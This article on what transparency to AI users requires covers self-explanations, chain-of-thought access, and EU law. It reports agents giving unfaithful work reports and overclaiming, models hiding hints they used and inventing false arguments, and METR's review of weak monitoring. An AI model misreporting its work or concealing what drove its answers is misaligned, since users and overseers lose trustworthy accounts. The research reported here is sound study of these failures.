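# What transparency to AI users requires beyond the explanations a model gives of itself

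## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent to its users?

In AI research, transparency is the extent to which people can correctly understand what an AI system does, how it works and how much to rely on it. The word has many other uses, and *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) gives seven definitions, ranging from disclosing how a company gathers data to publishing enough detail for others to reproduce a system's performance. Transparency to users is narrower. A user is a person who works with an AI system, or has it act for them, but did not build it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or work, usually with a model that someone else built. Both know the system mostly through its output, and the easiest way to learn more about an output is to ask the system about it.

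*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) reproduces an exchange from an earlier study of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user asks the model to translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, and it returns "O médico está aqui", with the masculine noun. When the user asks why it picked the masculine, the model answers that the English sentence leaves the doctor's gender open and that Portuguese nouns usually default to the masculine. This answer is mostly right about Portuguese grammar, but it doesn't show that a grammar rule led the model to "médico". A model trained on text in which most doctors are men could have produced the word for that reason and still given the same answer.

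### How a model produces text, and what an agent adds

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. Common words stay whole, while rarer ones are split into several tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Leiden", which one scheme splits into "Lei" and "den".

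The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things to them. An attention step mixes information from earlier positions in the text into each position, giving more weight to the positions that matter more there. A small network then reworks each position by itself. The list of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token it knows, and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

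P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the question is added to the text so far, and the model generates an explanation by the same procedure that produced the answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls the result an "exoplanation", a text that comes from outside the process it appears to explain. Sarkar argues that if a model has no access to information about how it produced an answer, no explanation it generates can reflect that information. The inference is sound, but the premise is doubtful. Attention draws on activations at earlier positions as well as on the words there, so some of the numbers behind the answer are still available while the model generates the explanation. Experiments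 are needed to determine whether the model uses them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), such an experiment has to show that a self-report is accurate and that it depends on the internal state it describes. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model can correctly output that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, merely because its training included the phrase.

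Many models now generate a chain of thought, which is text they write while working on a problem, before they answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so later steps can use the intermediate results written in this text.

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as file editors, browsers and other programs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that wraps around the model. The model generates a request, say to open a file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the model's text, and the model generates the next request. This repeats until the model generates a closing message instead. Some agents also hand parts of the job to helper agents, which run loops of their own. The helpers' activity may be recorded in separate files. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity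 in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had to gather those files before they could establish what a main agent and its helpers had read between them.

### Three kinds of self-explanation

A self-explanation is any account that a model generates of its own answer, reasoning or actions.

In the Portuguese case, the model gave its reason after its answer. The reason is supposed to identify the considerations that produced the answer, but it came too late to have influenced the answer itself. One can test such a reason by changing the consideration it names and seeing whether the answer changes too, or by looking for that consideration in the model's internal activity. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) covers both orders, answer first and explanation first. When the explanation comes first, it becomes part of the input from which the model generates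 its answer. Even a request for both at once can affect the answer, because the request is itself input.

A chain of thought is presented as the model's reasoning. The model writes it before the answer, so the answer may depend on it, but that isn't guaranteed. The model's layers also do a great deal of computation at every token that never appears as text, and the model can reach an answer that way even when the written steps lead to a different answer or none. The available checks are changing or deleting a step to see whether the answer changes, and comparing the steps with the model's internal activity.

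A work report is the message in which an agent tells the user what it did and what it achieved. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that these reports matter because developers rarely follow each action, and agents that resume the job later also start from records of earlier work. They treat a report as a collection of checkable claims, and they count a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes further than the records support.

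One of their cases concerns a program whose database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the effect was false. Each database command began with a comment, which caused the new routine to discard it.

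An agent's execution trace and the state of the files and programs it worked on can settle a dispute over its work report. The trace records the agent's tool calls, their results and its messages. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do. This definition does not require guessing the agent's intent. It also does not depend on whether the task succeeded, since an agent can accurately report an unfinished job or misreport a finished one.

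### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. It is faithful if it identifies what produced the output. Similarly, an agent's report on its work is faithful if it matches what the agent did.

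A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's research on the internals of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. If a user asks how it did this, it describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Inside the model, the researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that determined its last digit, which then combined to give the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly. The researchers also warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The tracing is therefore good evidence that the model didn't use the school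 method, but it isn't a complete account of how the model calculated the sum.

The answer, 95, is still correct. For this reason, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, and it can then help the user see the mistake.

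Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and have no use for the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

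This standard may be too high, since people do not reliably meet it either. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what researchers mean by an interpretable model, acknowledges that people may decide by one process and explain by another. Someone who asks "why?" also often wants a justification rather than a causal account. Sarkar argues that a person with a spreadsheet formula written by a model needs to know what the formula does far more than how the model came to write it. The remark about Portuguese grammar can likewise help a reader judge the translation, whether or not it reflects how the model produced it. An unfaithful explanation can therefore have some value as an argument for the answer. It is much less useful to a rejected job applicant who wants to know whether race affected the decision, because that is a question about causes, and a persuasive list of other reasons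 does not answer it.

### Evidence that does not depend on the model's word

Testing a model's explanation of itself requires evidence other than another such explanation. That evidence can come from the model's internal activity, its behaviour when the input changes, or records of its actions.

A model's activations exist whether or not the model describes them, and researchers can read some of their content and alter it to see how the output changes. This is the most direct evidence of how an answer was produced, but it is also the hardest for users to get. It requires access to the model's internals, and as Liao and Vaughan note, developers keep most of the powerful models behind an interface that shows only inputs and outputs. A reading of activations is also an interpretation and can be mistaken.

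Anyone who can type a prompt can change the input and see how a model's behaviour changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its test on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, once with the explanation and once without, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. If the explanation is faithful, the predictions should be more accurate with it than without it.

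The Portuguese conversation allows a rough version of this. The user then asked which professions have a feminine default in Portuguese, and the model's list included "teacher". Someone who believed what the model said about defaults would expect it to translate "The teacher is here" with a feminine noun. In a new session, the model used the masculine, "O professor está aqui", and when the user asked why, it again cited the masculine default.

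A single miss of this sort is weak evidence, because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Small changes in wording matter too. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change a model's answer. A careful tester therefore repeats each comparison and varies the wording. Even then, the result shows which inputs affect the answer, but not how they do so inside the model.

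*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes building explanations for users from an agent's execution trace, with a structured step-by-step report in between so that an auditor can follow the final narrative back to the trace. Traces show that a command ran and what it returned, but not why the agent issued it. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched once a single line unique to that file has entered the agent's text, so the agent may not have read a touched file thoroughly. A trace also includes the agent's own messages, which are no more independent than the work report. The tool calls and their results are the part that can contradict the report.

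### Four questions

Several researchers have proposed criteria for a good explanation. Liao and Vaughan want it to be faithful, understandable to the person who receives it and useful for that person's goals, and they extend these criteria to every approach to transparency. Mei and colleagues ask for information that is honest, that a user can understand, and that helps explain the behaviour the user has seen. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate qualities that each need their own evaluation.

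None of these lists has a separate entry for checking. The Portuguese case suggests that it needs one, because a true reason and a false one would have looked the same on the user's screen. With that addition, there are four questions to ask of an explanation, a readout of internal activity, a log or any other form of transparency:

1. Is it true of the system?
2. Can someone other than the model check it?
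3. Can this reader understand it?
4. Does it improve what the reader does?

An explanation can be more or less true to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic will nearly always find a counter-example. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. Someone other than the user can check this. A patient will not read an execution trace, but a hospital's engineer or an outside auditor could if given access.

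The third question is about "this reader" because the answer varies between readers, and readers can be wrong about it. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing while a doctor sees that the reasoning is bad.

Improvement means better decisions, and above all calibrated reliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows why improvement cannot substitute for truth. A tool is supposed to highlight the words behind each of a model's answers. Instead, it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although every highlight was false. A complete printout of a model's activations would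 be true but would help almost no one.

The four questions are a working standard, and evidence could count against them. They would be too strict if people decided well with the help of accounts that nobody can verify, and too lax if an account could pass all four and still leave out what the user most needed to know.

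## What do users and deployers need to know, and what are they shown?

What users most need to know depends on what they have to decide. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has to decide whether to believe the answer. A company that buys a system to rank job applications has to decide whether the system is good enough to use, and then, for each vacancy, whether to accept its ranking. A rejected applicant has to decide whether to complain.

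### What different people ask for

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed three groups between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or work it into products) and 56 policymakers. Each person rated the importance of 13 transparency features, such as source citations, confidence indicators, information about training data and independent audits, and reported whether a tool they used offered each one. The researchers calculated a "gap" for each feature by converting the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracting the percentage of people who reported the feature as available, leaving out anyone who didn't know.

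Users, policymakers and builders all rated the features as important, with averages between 82 and 84. On average, users reported that 47% of the features were available, compared with 60% for policymakers and 65% for builders. The average gap between importance and availability was therefore about 35 points for users, 23 for policymakers and 19 for builders, though elsewhere the paper gives 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. Only 28% of users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders.

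The gap is an odd measure because it subtracts a share of people from a rating. It also depends on what people have noticed. Among those who answered yes or no, 80% of builders said privacy information was available, but only 66% of users did. The two groups' tools probably did not differ that much in whether they had a privacy policy. Smith and colleagues suggest that builders know better where to look. If so, part of the gap reflects how hard information is to find, and publishing more of it would not help with that part.

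Users most wanted help judging whether an output was true. In a low-stakes scenario, each group most often chose sources, an explanation and an indication of confidence as the most useful features. Sources were most popular among users, 72% of whom chose them, compared with 48% of builders. Confidence indicators had the largest gap for users, at 55 points. When the scenario changed to a health question, the share of users who wanted the system's limits of use spelled out rose from 12% to 44%. A focus group of 20 users raised the same themes, and some participants also asked who would hold the companies responsible.

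Some of these requested features are easier to check than others. A reader can open a cited source, and a tester can compare confidence scores with how often the answers are right. But an explanation in everyday terms of how the model produced its output is usually a self-explanation, which the reader has to take on trust. The survey counted such explanations as one feature and did not separate true ones from merely plausible ones, so its results don't show how much users would value an explanation they knew might be false.

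Professional role seems to matter less than the task. Policymakers who imagined checking a chatbot's answer for a policy briefing wanted much the same things as in the low-stakes scenario. Builders who imagined choosing between models turned to evidence about the whole system, and the share with at least one feature such as audits or benchmarks in their top three rose from 56% to 77%. But only one group saw each high-stakes scenario, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of role from that of task. Technical training also doesn't guarantee that people will make good use of what they are given. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study in which charts from popular interpretability tools often gave data scientists a false sense of security.

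People who build multi-agent systems want more specific things. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 early adopters at one large technology company, eight in technical jobs and five in roles such as design and product management. All had built a multi-agent system, either a working tool or a prototype. One wanted to see what information an agent had each time it made a decision, because errors can arise at that point. Another wanted to know which information the agents had fetched, how they had chosen their tools and what they had passed to each other. A third thought the display should follow the structure of the work, with a scrollable group chat for agents that exchange messages and a flow diagram for agents that carry out a business process.

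The catch-22 in the title came from a participant who argued that businesses need transparency to trust a system enough to rely on it, yet buyers rarely ask about transparency until someone has convinced them that the system works. Another participant observed that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. This habit causes problems with agents, because nobody can go back and log an event that has already happened.

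Thirteen volunteers from one company cannot represent builders in general, let alone users. One participant thought users should get high-level summaries that build trust, while developers get the detail they need to find bugs. Another considered it too early to design transparency for users at all. The users in the survey wanted to check whether an answer was accurate, and a smooth summary can build trust while making that harder. Other participants were closer to the survey's users. One had tried showing confidence estimates with replies, and two wanted users to be told what a product can't do.

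Deployers need information that only other companies have. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hypothetical recruitment system. The system extracts facts from CVs, converts them into numbers, scores each candidate against the job description and draws up a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final choice. A general-purpose model from an outside developer handles several of these steps. The company that assembles the system has to document its data, accuracy and risks, but the model's developer holds much of the relevant information. If the company doesn't receive it, the employer using the system struggles to oversee it, and applicants bear the consequences. The analysis is legal and conceptual, so it identifies where information can go missing but not how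 often it does.

The survey does not include such applicants, since its three groups all use, build or regulate AI. A person affected by an AI-assisted decision may never have seen the system's output. Sources and confidence scores are of limited use to that person, who wants to know which facts about them counted and whether a correction would have changed the result.

### One answer, the system in general, or an agent at work

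These requests are about different things, and information about one often doesn't answer questions about another. Source citations, confidence and reasons are about a single answer. Training data, privacy, known weaknesses and audits are about the system in general. The early adopters' questions about fetched information and messages between agents are about a task still under way.

A developer may accurately report that its model answers 95% of medical questions correctly, but a patient cannot tell from that figure whether a particular answer is wrong. Likewise, a faithful explanation of one rejected application does not show how the system treats applicants as a group, so anyone who suspects discrimination needs results across many applications.

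Each kind of information is also needed at a different time. General information about a model stays useful until the developer changes the model. An explanation of one answer has to arrive before the user acts on that answer. Information about an agent at work has to arrive while someone can still stop the agent, and be short enough for that person to take in. A full record that nobody reads until the next day can help an investigation but doesn't prevent the damage.

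### What the main providers return

Most deployers reach a model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back. Deployers can pass on to users no more than the API returns.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the main closed models, withhold the chain of thought and return at most a summary of it, according to their developer guides (Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models). The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and its API returns the chain of thought as text alongside the answer, as documented in *Thinking Mode*. Mistral, a French company, also returns the full text for two of its models. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, compared several interfaces and found reasoning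 text in those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two other Chinese models.

| Provider or model | What the API returns of the chain of thought | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | A summary that a different model writes | On request for newer models, by default for some older ones |
| OpenAI | A summary | On request, in some cases after the organisation has verified its identity |
| Google (Gemini) | A summary, which may be missing for simple questions | On request |
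| DeepSeek | The full text | By default |
| Mistral (Small and Medium) | The full text | When the caller chooses high reasoning effort |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | The full text | With the answer |

The closed providers' APIs can return the chain of thought to the deployer in encrypted form. The deployer's software sends the encrypted block back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's servers then decrypt it. A deployer can therefore hold a complete copy of the reasoning behind a disputed answer without being able to read it. The deployer also pays for that reasoning, since all three providers charge for the full text and not for the summary.

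Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer doesn't get around this, because on several current Claude models the request may lead to a refusal, which Anthropic categorizes as "reasoning_extraction". Access was once wider, according to Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, an earlier Chinese-language guide to the same feature. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models could, in rare cases, ask the sales team for it.

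A deployer of a closed model can see more of what the model does when it works as an agent. If the deployer's own software runs the tools, the deployer receives every request the model makes and supplies every result, so it can keep both. Anthropic is also testing a setting that hides the reasoning but shows short progress updates that some models write between tool calls. In one example from its guide, the model writes that it has confirmed a fault in a login routine and is editing a file to fix it. The update is a self-explanation, but the deployer can compare it with the tool call that follows. Users of the finished product see only what the deployer chooses to display.

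### Why providers withhold reasoning

The most concrete reason is commercial. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, and written reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answers. OpenAI's API discards earlier encrypted reasoning if a conversation moves to another organisation, another user or a less capable model, which OpenAI describes as a safeguard against distillation. By contrast, an older page of DeepSeek's documentation invited users to "view, display, and distill" the chain of thought.

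Providers also cite safety. Anthropic's guide gives "preventing misuse" as a purpose of summaries, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about o3 and o4-mini, states that users see reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". Neither describes the danger in detail. Part of it may be that a model can work through hazardous details in its reasoning before declining to include them in an answer.

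These are good reasons to keep raw reasoning from competitors and attackers, but weaker ones for keeping it from a hospital investigating an error or an auditor bound to secrecy. A provider could give such people access without making the reasoning public. Conklin and North recommend controlled access for researchers. They also cite work on the theft of reasoning from closed models, including from the encrypted blocks that customers hold, so the providers' concern has some basis.

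### What a summary can lose

A summary has to leave things out, and the reader cannot know what. Suppose a model considers a loan application for several thousand words, and one sentence mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. A summariser that keeps the main ideas may well drop that sentence, though it could be the one a rejected applicant most needs to see. A summary can also easily lose abandoned approaches, doubts and small slips in a calculation. Conklin and North warn of a related problem in designing their own workspace for users, where automatic grouping could hide a contradiction by replacing several conflicting statements with a single fluent one.

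A summary can also add things that weren't in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's guide includes an example in which a user asks for the capital of France. The summary describes the model as considering whether to mention the city's history, art and culture to add a little charm, then deciding to stay brief. The answer is one plain sentence. The model may have considered those additions, or the summariser may have embellished a very short piece of reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without the original text.

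Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, which it can test but its customers cannot. A summary may misrepresent the chain of thought, and the chain of thought may itself leave out what produced the answer. Showing the full text, as DeepSeek does, removes only the first problem. OpenAI estimates that its own models' reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which is far more than most people will read. A good summary may serve many users better, provided that someone they trust can compare it with the full text.

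### Why a deployer usually cannot read a closed model's activations

Activations are even harder to get than reasoning. The model computes them on the provider's servers, and the API returns only text, token counts and encrypted reasoning. Decrypting the reasoning would reveal the text the model wrote, not the numbers it used to generate that text.

A deployer can run an open-weight model on its own machines and record the model's activations. This requires suitable hardware and people who can interpret the activations. A deployer that uses the same model through the developer's API can't do this. DeepSeek's API, for example, returns reasoning text but no activations.

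According to Conklin and North, a deployer can make sense of internal readings only if the API supplies, for each one, the layer and token it came from, the method and version that produced it, and how much of the original activation the method failed to reproduce. They also want interfaces to state when no reading is available, instead of generating a substitute that looks like a measurement.

It is unclear how many users would want such readings. None of the 13 features in the survey by Smith and colleagues was a reading of internal activity, and users are unlikely to ask for something they have never seen. Specialists are more likely to read them, and could use activations to check an answer or a self-explanation on users' behalf.

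### Published documentation

Developers publish model cards and system cards to answer general questions about a system. These documents describe how the developer tested a model, what it is for and where it fails. They are written mostly for experts, who are also most of their readers. In the survey, 29% of users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. Users who knew of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking.

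The best-known measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. In the edition published in December 2025, the average score fell to about 41, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall reflects the addition of new companies and indicators, so it doesn't mean that each company now discloses less. The large differences within a single year are easier to interpret. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, although IBM has less at stake in the race for the most capable model than some lower-scoring companies.

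Documentation of agents is thinner. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), examined 30 widely used agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. A deployer choosing between agents often has to run its own tests or rely on reputation.

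Both indices record whether information is public, but not whether it is true or whether what a company left out would change a reader's conclusions. A review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much an omission can matter. Anthropic had published a risk report stating that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for which it had seen material that the public version leaves out.

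METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound reasons to withhold the examples, such as not wanting to teach people how to evade its monitoring, which is a reason to let outside assessors see such material and publish their conclusions, as METR did.

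### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its most extensive duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act, a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is a "provider", even if another company built the model inside it. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on a closed model is a provider, and the employer who uses the tool is a deployer.

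In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the wording of Articles 13 and 26 unchanged and changed only one paragraph of Article 50, on codes of practice for labelling AI-generated content. It also moved the dates on which the high-risk duties begin, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out.

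| Article | Who must inform whom, and of what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems give deployers instructions for use and design the system so that deployers can interpret its output | December 2027 for uses in Annex III, August 2028 for products in Annex I |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems arrange human oversight, keep logs and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them | The same dates |
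| 50 | Providers and deployers tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark or label certain AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems |
| 86 | Deployers explain to an affected person what role a high-risk system played in a decision | 2 August 2026, though it depends on high-risk rules that begin in December 2027 |

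Article 50 is the article most users will notice. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers every chatbot unless it is already obvious that the user is dealing with a machine. It requires disclosure that AI is involved, but not of why the AI gave a particular answer or how reliable the answer is, which users in the survey most wanted to know.

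Articles 13 and 26 go further. Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct and complete, and to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it becomes risky. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can provide to explain its output. Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. These requirements would help the bank and the recruiters whom Punzi and colleagues have in mind, but none of them apply to either before December 2027.

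The amendment also requires companies to share some information with each other. If a firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give it technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing. A provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Separately, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act leaves the details to that agreement, so a small firm's access may depend on how well it bargains with a much larger supplier.

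Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation when they suffer a significant adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk system in nearly any of the Annex III categories. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, because Article 86 is not among the exceptions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right effectively before then.

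An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives a right of this kind to people subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. They are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at its assessment.

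The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company says the information is a trade secret, it has to submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it may not cover a shortlist from which a recruiter makes a real choice.

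None of these provisions uses the word "faithful" or prescribes a test of faithfulness. Article 50 doesn't require an explanation. Article 13 requires correct instructions, but a system with a correct manual can still give false reasons for individual outputs. Article 86 requires a clear and meaningful explanation, and a court might well hold that a false one is not meaningful, but the text does not settle this. The ruling in C-203/22 comes closest to requiring faithfulness, because it calls for a description of the procedure the company actually applied, and a plausible reason that had no part in the result would not provide one.

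This would be a hard standard to meet for a deployer that asks a closed model why it rejected someone and forwards the reply. The deployer could not show that the reply describes what happened, because the deployer can read neither the model's full reasoning nor its activations. It could, however, take the route the Court suggested by resubmitting the application with one fact changed, repeating this often enough to rule out chance, and telling the person whether the outcome changed. This requires only ordinary access to the model.

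## How faithful are the explanations a model gives of its own answers?

Most tests of self-explanations involve changing something in the input, observing what happens to the answer, and checking whether the explanation is consistent with the result. An explanation can fail by leaving out something that changed the answer or by citing something that made no difference, and the main tests differ in which of these errors they detect.

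### Hint tests

In a hint test, the tester asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of these switches in which the explanation mentions the cue.

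Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in April 2025, examining the chains of thought of two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some cues were neutral, like the professor's opinion, and others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and giving it the correct answer. On average, Claude mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases in which it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For the group of cues that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the cue were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

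In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought. Often they made up a false argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic noted that quizzes with planted hints are contrived, and that the questions may have been too easy for the models to need a chain of thought.

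More recent models often acknowledge hints at higher rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with published weights on 498 exam questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint led a model to switch its answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint anywhere from 39.7% of the time for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The hint that models acknowledged least often, in 35.5% of cases, was that they had given the suggested answer earlier.

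DeepSeek-R1 scored about 75% in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Part of the difference may come from how each study decided what counts as acknowledging a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 chains of thought. The first searched for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models to judge cases where the search found nothing. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

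| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of method also changed the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The methods disagreed most about hints from a professor. If a model writes that the professor favours C and then argues for C on other grounds, a phrase search counts that as acknowledging the hint, but a stricter judge may decide that the model mentioned the professor's view only as an aside. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the scoring rule, and scores from different studies are hard to compare.

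These scores also describe text that many users never see. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in the chain of thought and in the final answer separately, across 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. The keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases and in neither text in 11.8%, so about two-thirds of the answers contained none of the keywords. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, although its chain of thought contained the keywords 93% of the time. Someone who sees only the answer therefore misses a good deal, though the true gap between the two texts may be smaller, because the keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern" that can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning.

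### Is an omission the same as a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought might describe real steps towards an answer without mentioning the hint.

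To test this, they took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the written reasoning had influenced it. The answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of the failed cases for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the professor hint, but the share was mostly below 20% for the other two models. They also found that a hint could change the reasoning, and through it the answer, even when the chain of thought never mentioned the hint.

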